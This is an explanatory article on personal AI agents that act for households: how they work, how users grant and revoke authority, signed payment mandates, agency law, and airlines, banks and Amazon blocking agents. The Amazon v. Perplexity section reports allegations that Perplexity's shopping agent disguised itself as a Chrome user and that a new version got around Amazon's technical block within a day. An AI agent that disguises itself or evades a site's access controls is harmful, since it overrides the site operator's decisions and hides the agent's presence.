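# AI agents that act for people in travel, home safety and daily tasks: safety and trust

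## What is an AI agent that acts for a household member?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks through other systems, such as booking a flight, paying a bill or locking a door. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text in reply, which is all a chatbot does. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Barbara Ortutay, Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps someone word a reply to a coworker, while an agent can in theory receive the coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer on its own.

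The word "agent" is much older in law, where it means a person or company with authority to act for somebody else. Software is neither a person nor a company, but people now give it much the same jobs, and many of the open questions about AI agents come from that mismatch. On October 30, 2026, the British authorities for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers*.

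### How the agent works

A language model on its own can only write. To let it act, the company that runs the agent gives the model a list of tools with short descriptions, such as opening a web page, searching the mailbox, adding an event to the calendar or paying with the saved card. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and the details in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next step, which may be another tool request, a question to the user or a message that the job is done. The agent is this loop, which runs a handful of times for a small errand and perhaps hundreds of times for a long one.

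OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an errand in which someone bought a TV a few weeks ago and the store now sells it for $300 less. An agent with a standing request to watch for price drops might first search the mailbox for the receipt to find the order number, date and price. It would then check today's price on the store's website and look up the store's price-match policy. If the policy covers 14 days and the purchase is 20 days old, the errand ends. If the purchase still qualifies, the agent drafts a refund request and stops, because OpenAI has put an approval step there, meaning the agent must get the user's consent before continuing. If the user consents, the agent sends the request. It then reads the store's answer, and the loop may start again.

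No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. OpenAI writes in *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which describes an earlier product, that the agent plans as it goes and picks its own tools, so it can do the same task differently on different runs. This lets an agent handle a website nobody prepared it for, but it also means that one errand done well is fairly weak evidence that the next will go well.

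Even the TV refund requires access to a mailbox, a browser and probably an account at the store. Canceling a subscription requires more. *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how the startup Instinct's agent does it. The agent opens the seller's website, logs in, fetches the verification code from a mailbox the user has let it read, and clicks through the remaining steps. Websites send those codes to check that the account holder is present. An agent that can read the mailbox passes the check, so access to email also helps it get into accounts on other sites. Other errands require access to a calendar (to avoid booking a flight during a dentist's appointment, for example), a payment card, text messages, or the account that controls a lock or a thermostat.

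People don't usually hand all this over on the first day. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, says that roughly 40% of users link a credit card after about three weeks, and that about 80% of those who link sensitive accounts and find the product useful stay with it. These are the founder's own figures, and the people who link a card presumably already liked the product.

### Advice, commands and representation

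The same product can do quite different jobs for its user, and the risks depend more on the job than on the product.

An AI agent can give advice. When a traveler asks about hotels in Lisbon, it lists a few and the traveler books one. Bad advice causes harm only if the traveler follows it, and the traveler has a chance to notice the problem first.

An AI agent can carry out a fixed command, such as "turn off the hall light" or "set a timer for ten minutes." The command includes everything the agent needs to know, and anyone in the room can tell whether it worked.

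An agent can also act as a representative. The person states an aim, and the agent chooses how to meet it and commits the person to that choice. Huxiu gives an example from Instinct in which the user says, in effect, "I need to be in New York tonight." The agent checks the calendar, books a flight, a hotel and a car, and remembers the user's seat and meal preferences.

That request doesn't specify a price, an airport or a hotel, so the agent has discretion to choose them. The user can narrow that discretion with a mandate, which is a set of stated limits such as a price cap, a date range or a list of sellers. But no mandate covers every choice, such as whether a flight at six in the morning is better than one at nine if it costs $90 less. A human assistant who had worked for the user for some years would know, while a new one would ask or guess.

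The agent can also bind the user. Once it completes the purchase, the traveler has a ticket and is subject to its refund rules. An agent can also commit the user before any payment. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta says its agent can negotiate for people, and gives selling a car for more as one of the results. If an agent tells a buyer "the owner would take $9,000", the owner will have trouble asking for $10,000 afterwards.

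An agent also needs private facts to choose well for its user, including some that the other party lacks, such as the budget, the deadline, or which family member uses a wheelchair. A hotel would like to know that a traveler must be in New York tonight before it quotes a rate. Some of the information is about other people. In Meta's example of a helpful Muse, the agent plans a dinner party and remembers the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Those restrictions can reveal a friend's religion or illness, even though the friends never signed up for the service.

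Seen this way, the products now on the market are representatives with limited authority, at least where money is concerned. OpenAI and Meta both have their agents ask the user before making a purchase. The user makes the final commitment, but the agent has already exercised much of the discretion by choosing the shop and the item and dropping the alternatives. A user can catch a wrong total on the approval screen, but will find it much harder to notice that the agent left out a better flight.

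### Who is involved

Suppose one parent in a family of four signs up for an agent. That parent is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The company that runs the agent and offers it to the public is the provider. A human assistant keeps what they know in their own memory, but OpenAI, Meta and Instinct each run their agents in the cloud, so every errand goes through the provider. The provider also has its own costs to cover and does its own business with some of the sellers.

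The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, such as a hotel, a bank or the stranger who wants the car. It can be fairly unsuspecting. Huxiu retells a story about a couple who appeared on the big screen at the US Open tennis tournament. They wanted the clip and gave Instinct their seat numbers. The agent spent 18 hours emailing the tournament, looking for recordings and asking customer service, until it reached the editing staff and got the file.

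The counterparty may also be software. Dotson (2026) reports in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* that Instinct's agents can settle plans with the agents of a user's friends and coworkers, trading files and schedules. Sellers have agents too. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Takes the Wheel in Travel Planning and Booking* covers an Expedia agent that handles changes and cancellations, and Trip.com's TripGenie, which plans and books whole trips. To a traveler, these feel much like Muse or Instinct. But Expedia and Trip.com are both the agent's provider and the traveler's counterparty, which matters to a traveler who wants an agent that represents their side.

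The other parent, the two children, the grandmother who visits in the summer and the babysitter are occupants, meaning people who live in or visit the home whether or not they chose the agent. They never accepted its terms, and the approval requests go to somebody else's phone. This hardly matters when the agent books a flight for one person, but it matters a lot more when the agent reads a shared family calendar, listens in the kitchen or controls the front door.

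### What is on sale in late 2026

Voice assistants came first, with Apple's Siri in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014, and for years they mostly took fixed commands. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* recounts that OpenAI released Operator, an early agent, at the start of 2025 and limited it to subscribers paying $200 a month. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 on cheaper plans, and OpenAI advertised it for booking trips and arranging dinner parties. In Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had trained the agent to ask permission before online purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks like banking. The agents of 2026 differ mainly in that they keep working after the user closes the app, without waiting for the next request.

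Instinct estimates in Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026) that an agent that runs around the clock needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of one that only answers when spoken to. The cost of that computing power largely explains who can get which product, and at what price.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the company's AI agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes them as "always-on." A dot runs inside ChatGPT and has its own cloud computer. It can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. A user might ask a dot to watch the internet bill for a price increase, or to check apartment listings against a budget and a list of must-haves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge,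 2026) reports that a dot can fill in saved website logins with the user's permission and, in the United States, pay through ChatGPT Wallet once the user approves the purchase. A page in the app lists what the dot is doing and what it is monitoring in the background. OpenAI also plans to give each dot an email address, so that people can copy it into a conversation about when to meet.

At first, people needed the $100-a-month Pro plan to use dots on a personal account. On December 2, OpenAI added dots to the $20 Plus plan and made them available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) connects the lower price to cheaper computing. OpenAI now sends different tasks to different models, and by its own measurements, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

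Meta released Muse, an AI agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people aged 18 and over. Users message it as they would a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp. It sends email, books travel, fills out forms, negotiates, and works on longer projects such as a year's exercise plan. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud, where a second program called Sentinel must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Muse can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe, which issues a card number that works for one purchase. Nearly all of this comes from Meta's own account, which describes the design but doesn't establish how well it works.

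Muse is free for most tasks, with paid plans for heavy users. It reached the UK in late November. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters as saying that Muse has been downloaded millions of times since September. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its EU launch on December 7.

Instinct is unusual among these agents. Its maker is about a year old, has 14 employees, and raised $1 billion in late September at a valuation of $10 billion. The agent has no app. It has a phone number, an email address and a cloud computer, and people text it, call it or forward it their mail. More than nine in ten users mainly talk to it. It also makes phone calls to book restaurant tables and doctor's appointments and to dispute bills. *Instinct invite* (Neely, 2026), a post by a user who works as a consultant in Sydney and says he has no stake in the company, lists a morning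 news brief, inbox management, bookings and commute warnings among the agent's jobs. The post ends with an invitation link. People joined through invitations that autumn, and Huxiu found them selling for $300 on eBay.

Instinct is free for users and carries no advertising. Sellers pay it a commission. Shinn says that purchases through the agent run at about $1 billion a year, around half of it for travel, and that high-end hotels are willing to pay 20% to 30% on a completed booking. A commission of that size gives the company a reason to care which hotel the agent picks.

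Amazon and Google started with assistants that were already in the home, on speakers and screens connected to lights, locks, thermostats and cameras. Alexa Plus is a version of Alexa that Amazon rebuilt on language models. PYMNTS reports that it now lets people make travel reservations by voice and keeps track of the conversation from planning through booking to later changes. Amazon announced it in February 2025, starting in the United States, and included it in the Prime membership, with everyone else paying $19.99 a month. In October 2025, Google began moving its home speakers and displays from Google Assistant to its Gemini models through an early-access program. The basic assistant was free at that point, but extras such as open-ended conversation required a subscription, starting at $10 a month.

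Much of what a household asks of a speaker is still a fixed command that takes no judgment, such as dimming the lights. An agent told to "lock up once everyone has left" has to judge who counts as everyone, including whether the grandmother asleep upstairs does.

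## How does a user give an agent authority, limit it and take it back?

People have acted through secretaries, brokers and travel agents for centuries, and the law has fairly settled rules about when a deal made by representatives binds the person they represent. US courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which distinguishes what that person allowed from what the other side had reason to believe was allowed.

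Actual authority is the power the principal gave the representative. It can be express ("buy the ticket, but don't go over $600") or implied, as when an assistant told to arrange a trip also books the airport taxi. A representative has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal said or did, that the principal wants it done.

An agent has apparent authority when the person it acts for says or does something that leads the counterparty to reasonably believe the agent is authorized. Suppose a woman introduces her assistant to a travel agency as the person who books her trips, then privately tells the assistant never to spend more than $600. If the assistant books a flight for $640, the booking binds her, because the agency reasonably relied on her introduction and never heard about the limit. She can seek the extra $40 from the assistant. A stranger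 who phones the agency and claims to work for her has no apparent authority, because she did nothing to support the claim.

A private limit binds the representative but often doesn't protect the principal against the counterparty. This matters for AI agents because most of the limits people give them are private. For example, when a user types "no more than $600" into a chat, the airline doesn't see it.

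### Where the comparison with a human fails

According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense because it is an instrument of the person who uses it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), writing from an engineering perspective in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, also say that an AI agent has no legal personhood and so can't be held liable.

If a human representative makes a booking that exceeds the principal's limits and doesn't bind the principal, the counterparty can usually sue the representative, because a person who claims to act for somebody else implicitly guarantees the power to do so. If the booking does bind the principal, the principal can try to recover the money from the representative. Nobody can sue software, and it owns nothing to pay with, so any claim has to go to the user, the provider or the seller.

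The test for actual authority is also hard to apply to AI agents. It depends on what the representative reasonably believed, and a court can't call a language model as a witness. The court would probably have to decide how a sensible reader would have understood the user's words.

An agent can still make a contract for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, recognizes contracts that software forms even when no human reviewed the terms. An airline ticket that an agent buys is therefore valid. If the user never wanted the ticket, the case is harder, and much depends on what the user can prove about the authority they gave the agent.

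### Logging in as the user, or with a token

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to let it log in as the user. Instinct's agent does this when it cancels a subscription, and a dot does it when it fills in a saved password. The website then treats the agent as the account holder.

The agent can then do everything the user can do there, including changing the delivery address or closing the account. The website logs all of it as the user's activity. Apparent authority hardly makes sense here either, because the seller thinks it is dealing with the customer in person and so has no belief about a representative. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, South (2025) calls this impersonation and argues that delegation should replace it.

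Delegation usually runs on OAuth, the system behind the "allow this app to access your account" screens. If a user named Maria wants an agent to read her email, it works roughly like this:

1. The provider sends Maria to the mail service's own login page, so her password never reaches the agent.
2. She logs in there, and the mail service lists what the agent wants to do, such as reading messages or sending them. Each of these permissions is a scope.
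3. If she agrees, the mail service gives the provider an access token, a string of characters that works like a visitor's pass.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, still valid and broad enough for the request, and refuses if it isn't.

With a basic token, the mail service may be able to link a request only to Maria's account and the app that asked for access. South's paper recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name both the user and the agent. In plain words, such a token might read "this agent, acting for Maria, may read mail until three o'clock." The mail service can then record that the agent opened a message, apply stricter rules to the agent than to Maria, and block the agent without locking her out.

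The main advantage of scopes is that the service enforces them. If the token covers reading but not sending, the mail service will refuse to send a message however badly the model has misunderstood Maria. A limit set in the chat holds only as long as the model follows it.

Scopes are imprecise, however. A user who wants the agent to find one receipt for a TV often has to give it access to the whole mailbox, because the mail service doesn't offer anything narrower. A scope also limits the kind of action an agent can take but not the quality of its choices, so permission to book flights covers even a terrible flight with two connections. Someone also has to work out what the user meant to allow. South contrasts clicking a button, which clearly grants permission, with forwarding an email thread and a short instruction, which leaves the agent to work out the limits of its own job.

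Agents that click through ordinary web pages avoid these checks, which apply to the interfaces that websites build for other software. South finds no clear mechanism for narrowing authority each time one agent passes part of an errand to another. An agent asked to "sort out dinner on Friday" could therefore give the restaurant's booking software access to the user's whole calendar.

It can also be unclear what exactly the user has authorized. Maria may connect her mailbox to an agent in October, and by December the provider may run it on a different model that behaves differently, while the access token stays the same. Ramil and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and measurements of its behavior, along with a time-limited authorization that can be traced to a responsible human. A household is unlikely to want a new consent screen for every model update,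 but it is unclear how much can change before the old consent no longer means much.

### Taking access back

An agent's access can end on its own when its access token expires, often after about an hour. For longer tasks, such as watching for a price drop for three weeks, the agent's provider usually also holds a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user for consent again.

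The user can also revoke access early, normally by removing the agent from the list of connected apps in the mail service's account settings. The service then stops issuing new tokens, but the agent may not lose access immediately. Some services check each token against a live list, while others check only its signature and expiry time, so the current token may keep working until it expires. Short token lifetimes limit this delay.

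If the agent has the user's password, the user can't cancel the agent's access separately. The user has to change the password and sign out every open session, which also signs out a spouse who shares the streaming or grocery account.

Revoking an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already done. A ticket it bought is still subject to the fare rules, and an email it sent is still in the recipient's inbox. If it told a buyer that the owner would take $9,000 for the car, the buyer still knows that. Removing the agent at the mail service also doesn't erase what the agent's provider copied while it had access, such as summaries of messages or notes about the family's habits. Some records are kept for good reasons. OpenAI's *How can I delete or remove my payment method* explains that removing a card used to pay OpenAI doesn't erase past invoices. Those invoices are useful to a customer who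 later disputes a charge.

In law, an agent's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority until the other party has reason to know that the actual authority has ended. A travel agency that has taken bookings from the same assistant for two years can generally rely on the next one, unless somebody tells it that the assistant has left. Someone who dismisses an AI agent during a negotiation would be wise to write to the other side as well.

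### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

Payments need better proof of consent than most errands because a bank or shop may later ask for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, starting with US Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and hides the real card details from the agent. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build it.

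Say a dot has found a pair of children's boots for $85, and the user has already added a card to the wallet. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user first reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

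The card network issues a payment token only after that. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The dot pays with it at the shop's existing checkout, and the charge goes to the real card. The card's rewards still apply, as do its protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

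The payment token protects well against theft of the card number, because criminals who break into the shop's database get only a stand-in. It doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong boots.

The record is good evidence that somebody who could pass the phone's security check approved those boots at that price. It can't prove that this person read the size, or that the boots match what they asked for three days earlier. The record would also look the same if another shop sold the same boots for $60.

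The shop needs a different kind of proof, because it has to tell a customer's agent from the bots it wants to keep out. OpenAI asks websites to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method in which a bot signs its requests and the site verifies the signature. The signature identifies the software but doesn't show that a particular customer agreed to a particular purchase, so the shop still relies on the payment for that. Even then, Pogorelec warns, the shop's fraud filter may decline a legitimate order, and some businesses refuse agents on principle.

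OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, approving them in advance within spending limits, categories or time periods instead of confirming each one (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Users would then no longer check the total before each purchase, so the proof that they authorized it would have to come from the limits themselves.

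### Signed mandates

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to address this problem. The protocol turns the mandate into a digitally signed document. The user's device signs the document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key made the signature and that nobody has altered the text since.

The original version has a cart mandate for purchases where the user is present. The seller signs an offer with the exact items and price, and the user signs to accept it. For purchases while the user is away, the user signs an intent mandate in advance. It contains a plain-language description of what they want, an expiry time and, optionally, a list of sellers and a requirement that the purchase be refundable. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank to show that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

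ChatGPT Wallet and a cart mandate both require the user to approve a specific basket. But a cart mandate uses Google's open protocol, so a seller or a bank can verify the signature without trusting the agent's provider. That would matter most in a dispute between the user and the provider, where the provider's own records would not be independent evidence.

Card networks address this through payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both from April 2025, give an agent its own payment tokens, and Visa's scheme lets the cardholder attach spending limits and conditions. Visa later added the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognize it. American Express has a program too, and Pogorelec reports that ChatGPT Wallet is the first integration with it. Because a network processes the payment, it can decline a charge over the limit.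 This is a big advantage over a signed document, which only helps if somebody reads it and acts on it.

A signed cart is strong evidence of what the seller offered and what the user's device accepted. A signed intent mandate is good proof of the limits, but people may still disagree about whether a purchase falls within them, especially when they are written in ordinary language. A network's record shows which agent charged how much at which shop, but often doesn't show what was bought.

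An intent mandate can make a user's private limit visible to the seller, which is useful under agency law. A seller that has seen a signed $600 cap can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend $640. But the seller also learns the most this customer will pay, so a hotel with a $250 room to sell would be tempted to charge more if it saw a $400 cap. The card network could hold the cap instead and refuse any charge above it, but then the seller couldn't check the agent's authority before making an offer. Cryptographic methods can prove that a price is under a cap without revealing the cap, but they would be less help with preferences such as "somewhere quiet, near the office."

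### A $600 limit and a $640 fare

Suppose Maria has to be in Denver from March 3 to March 6 and wants a refundable round trip for no more than $600. The agent finds only one refundable fare on those dates, and it costs $640. It also finds a nonrefundable ticket for $520.

If Maria gave the agent a standing mandate with those limits, it may not buy either ticket. It may keep looking until the mandate expires and tell her what it has found. A human assistant who had worked for her for ten years might well buy the ticket and explain later, because the $40 looks trivial. If Maria then accepted the purchase, knowing the facts, the law would treat it as authorized from the start, which lawyers call ratification. The agent shouldn't count on her approval afterwards, because then its limits wouldn't really restrict what it buys.

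How well the mandate holds depends on who enforces each part. If the card network applies the $600 cap, it will decline the $640 charge whatever the model concludes. It would probably still approve the $520 ticket, because it checks the amount and not the fare rules. The dates and the refund condition then depend on the model reading the airline's page correctly. A "refundable" field in a signed mandate helps if the airline publishes its terms in a form that software can compare, and if both sides mean the same thing by the word. Maria wants her money back, but the airline may mean a voucher. The cap is ambiguous too, because Maria didn't say whether it includes the $45 fee for a suitcase.

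With an approval step, the agent may ask her whether to book the $640 fare. If she agrees, she gives it new authority to buy that ticket at that price. Her approval doesn't raise the limit for her next trip, and it shouldn't cover the same seat at $700 if the price goes up while she is in a meeting. She can make a more informed decision if the screen shows "This is $40 over your limit, and there is nothing refundable for less on these dates" than if it shows only "Denver, March 3 to 6, $640," which she might approve without much thought.

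Suppose she only wrote "get me to Denver for the conference, nothing crazy." The $640 ticket is probably within the authority she implied, particularly if she usually pays about that much. The $520 ticket probably is too, since she never mentioned refunds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives a similar example, in which a request to "book a good hotel in New York" leads to a much more expensive room than the user expected. The agent hasn't clearly disobeyed an instruction. Vague instructions are the easiest to give, but they leave the user with the least evidence if she later objects to what the agent did.

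Maria could combine these by telling the agent that it can buy a refundable ticket for up to $600, should ask her if the price is between $600 and $700, and should otherwise keep looking. A sensible person would give a human assistant roughly the same instructions, and they add one sentence to the original request.

### How often the agent should ask

An agent that asks before every step might be the safest kind, but only if people read the questions. An agent that runs five errands a day with twenty steps each would ask 100 questions a day. If one step in 500 is wrong, the user will approve steps for five days, on average, before a wrong one comes up, and by then they may be pressing "yes" out of habit.

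South's paper warns of this reflexive approval as agents multiply and users face thousands of requests. Older research on phones suggests that the worry is justified. In a 2012 study of Android permissions, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen while installing an app. Those screens asked for access to data such as contacts and location, and people may well look more carefully at a request to spend $640. But if a payment screen appears four times a day, mostly for milk and bus tickets, many people could start to ignore it too.

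If an agent asks for permission less often, the user must allow more in advance. According to South's paper, advance permission for a flexible agent conflicts with least privilege, security engineers' rule that a program should get only the access its current task requires. Nobody knows beforehand which websites and accounts an errand will involve, so the user either grants too much or gets interrupted.

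An approval step protects the user only if they are paying attention. A spending cap enforced by the card network works even while they are asleep, but it allows any foolish purchase under the limit. A cap is probably better for small, frequent purchases. If the cap for groceries is $60 a week, the user can lose at most $60 in a week, and they can check the receipts on Sunday. Booking a flight, signing a lease or messaging the landlord is rare enough and hard enough to undo that asking for approval is worth the interruption, but the agent can compare 40 hotels without asking.

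By this standard, ChatGPT Wallet's check on every purchase is a reasonable start while people use agents only for occasional purchases. The check will work less well as people use agents more, so OpenAI's plan to let users approve purchases in advance makes sense, provided that something other than the model enforces the limits.

### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, a Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), would set common rules for much of this. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine analyzed it. It isn't law, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

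The bill would give users a right of delegation, which would require large online platforms to let them appoint an AI agent to act there on the same terms as themselves. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) sees the bill as an attempt to encourage independent agents that work for users and offset the power of the platforms. The agent would use a separate interface instead of logging in through the user's browser with the user's password, so the platform would know that it was dealing with an agent.

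According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents would have to keep auditable records in real time. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to pick open protocols for proof of delegation, or write standards where none exist. These protocols and standards would cover consent that is limited in scope and verifiable by others, revocation, and checks on the agent's identity, registration and actions.

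The U.S. Senate discussion draft that Warner released in June gives more detail, although the bill as introduced may differ. On request, users could see the records of what the agent did for them, except any they had told it to delete. An agent's requests would have to be verifiable. Users would get an easy way to revoke a delegation, and the platform would get prompt notice, which would help reduce the delay between a user dismissing an agent and the platform finding out. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it would not apply to a small hotel.

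Records like these would make it much easier to establish what Maria allowed and what her agent did, but they wouldn't settle whether she has to keep the $640 ticket. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide the loss when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its authority.

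## May an airline, shop or bank refuse to deal with the agent?

A business can turn an agent away even when the user has given it clear authority. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines said it would block personal AI agents that it hasn't authorized. *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (United Airlines, 2026) warns that travelers who share passwords with an agent may expose sensitive information, and that the agent may mistakenly buy things, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. It adds that automated steps could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a human has to confirm that the bags contain nothing banned, such as explosives.

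United plans to enforce the ban on its own website and app, and indirectly through travel agencies and fare aggregators, so an agent can't avoid it by booking elsewhere. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that the airline also changed its contract of carriage, the terms that come with every ticket, to bar unauthorized agents from booking, modifying or servicing tickets. United may cancel any reservation that breaks this rule.

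United's stated reasons don't all support such a wide ban. The check-in rule is a reason to have the traveler answer the question about the bags, which an approval step could achieve, but it is irrelevant to searching for a fare. The worry about passwords is more serious, although United could reduce it by giving agents their own limited access. United also has a commercial reason, as Cross reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the wording could also cover the tools travelers use to find seats they can book with miles.

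### Banks and Amazon

Several banks had acted a few weeks earlier. According to Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026), Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in October that the brokerage was blocking agents that try to log in for its clients. JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank wouldn't let outside agents into its systems, and Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) lists Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi as restricting them too.

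Schwab blocks dozens of attempts a week by AI agents to access customer accounts, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026). Wurster takes the small number as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their money. But Schwab can count only the attempts it recognizes, and Smalley (2026) writes in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* that banks and airlines find it increasingly hard to tell customers from their agents.

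Amazon blocked Muse on September 20. It had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that passwords are kept in secure storage, where the agent can't see them. These accounts can both be true. Hiding the password from the model reduces the chance that the model leaks it, but a company other than Amazon still holds the customer's login details.

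### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on this question concerns an older product, Comet, a web browser that the AI startup Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. If someone asks it for a coffee grinder from Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

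Amazon says it told Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that Perplexity's agents may not covertly enter its store, Press Gazette reports. A browser identifies itself to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's browser, Comet, sent the same string as Chrome, which made the assistant look like a human shopper. Amazon's complaint also alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity changed the string knowingly.

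Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1984 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or in excess of its authorization, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On March 9, 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is going on. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals decision. Power Ventures had sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission and continued after Facebook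 told it to stop, and the court held it liable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Chesney's injunction during the appeal.

On August 4, a three-judge panel of that court threw the injunction out. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The assistant is a tool and not a person, so the question is whether Perplexity used it to gain access.
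2. To access a computer means to enter it. Perplexity's servers got their screenshots from the user's computer and never contacted Amazon's servers directly.
3. The one who entered was therefore the user, with the assistant's help.
4. The act is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real doubts about its meaning against liability. On Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might face criminal charges for helping Perplexity get in.

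The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method. Smith considered this harm rather abstract. Smith also found it hard to say how much users would blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" on these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. So the decision makes it unlikely that using a browser assistant like Comet's counts as hacking, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve one.

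The reasoning may not protect the newer agents either. Muse, Instinct and OpenAI's dots run in the provider's cloud, so the provider's computers may connect to the shop. Smith expressly declined to say what would happen if a provider controlled its agent in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The district court still has to decide the case itself.

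PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon has acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and not Perplexity. Relying on contract law therefore has a drawback for Amazon, because it can most easily enforce those terms against its customers, for instance by closing their accounts, and they probably never read the terms.

### The argument for access

Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* reports Perplexity's argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions. A customer may search the shop, fill a basket and pay. People have always been able to do these things through someone else, and the law treats an authorized representative's acts as those of the person represented. If the agent does only what the customer asked and could have done personally, a shop that blocks the agent is also blocking the customer.

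The argument is stronger because customers already use software that acts on their behalf, and few people would think of banning it. Password managers fill in login forms, and screen readers read pages aloud. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address at checkout.

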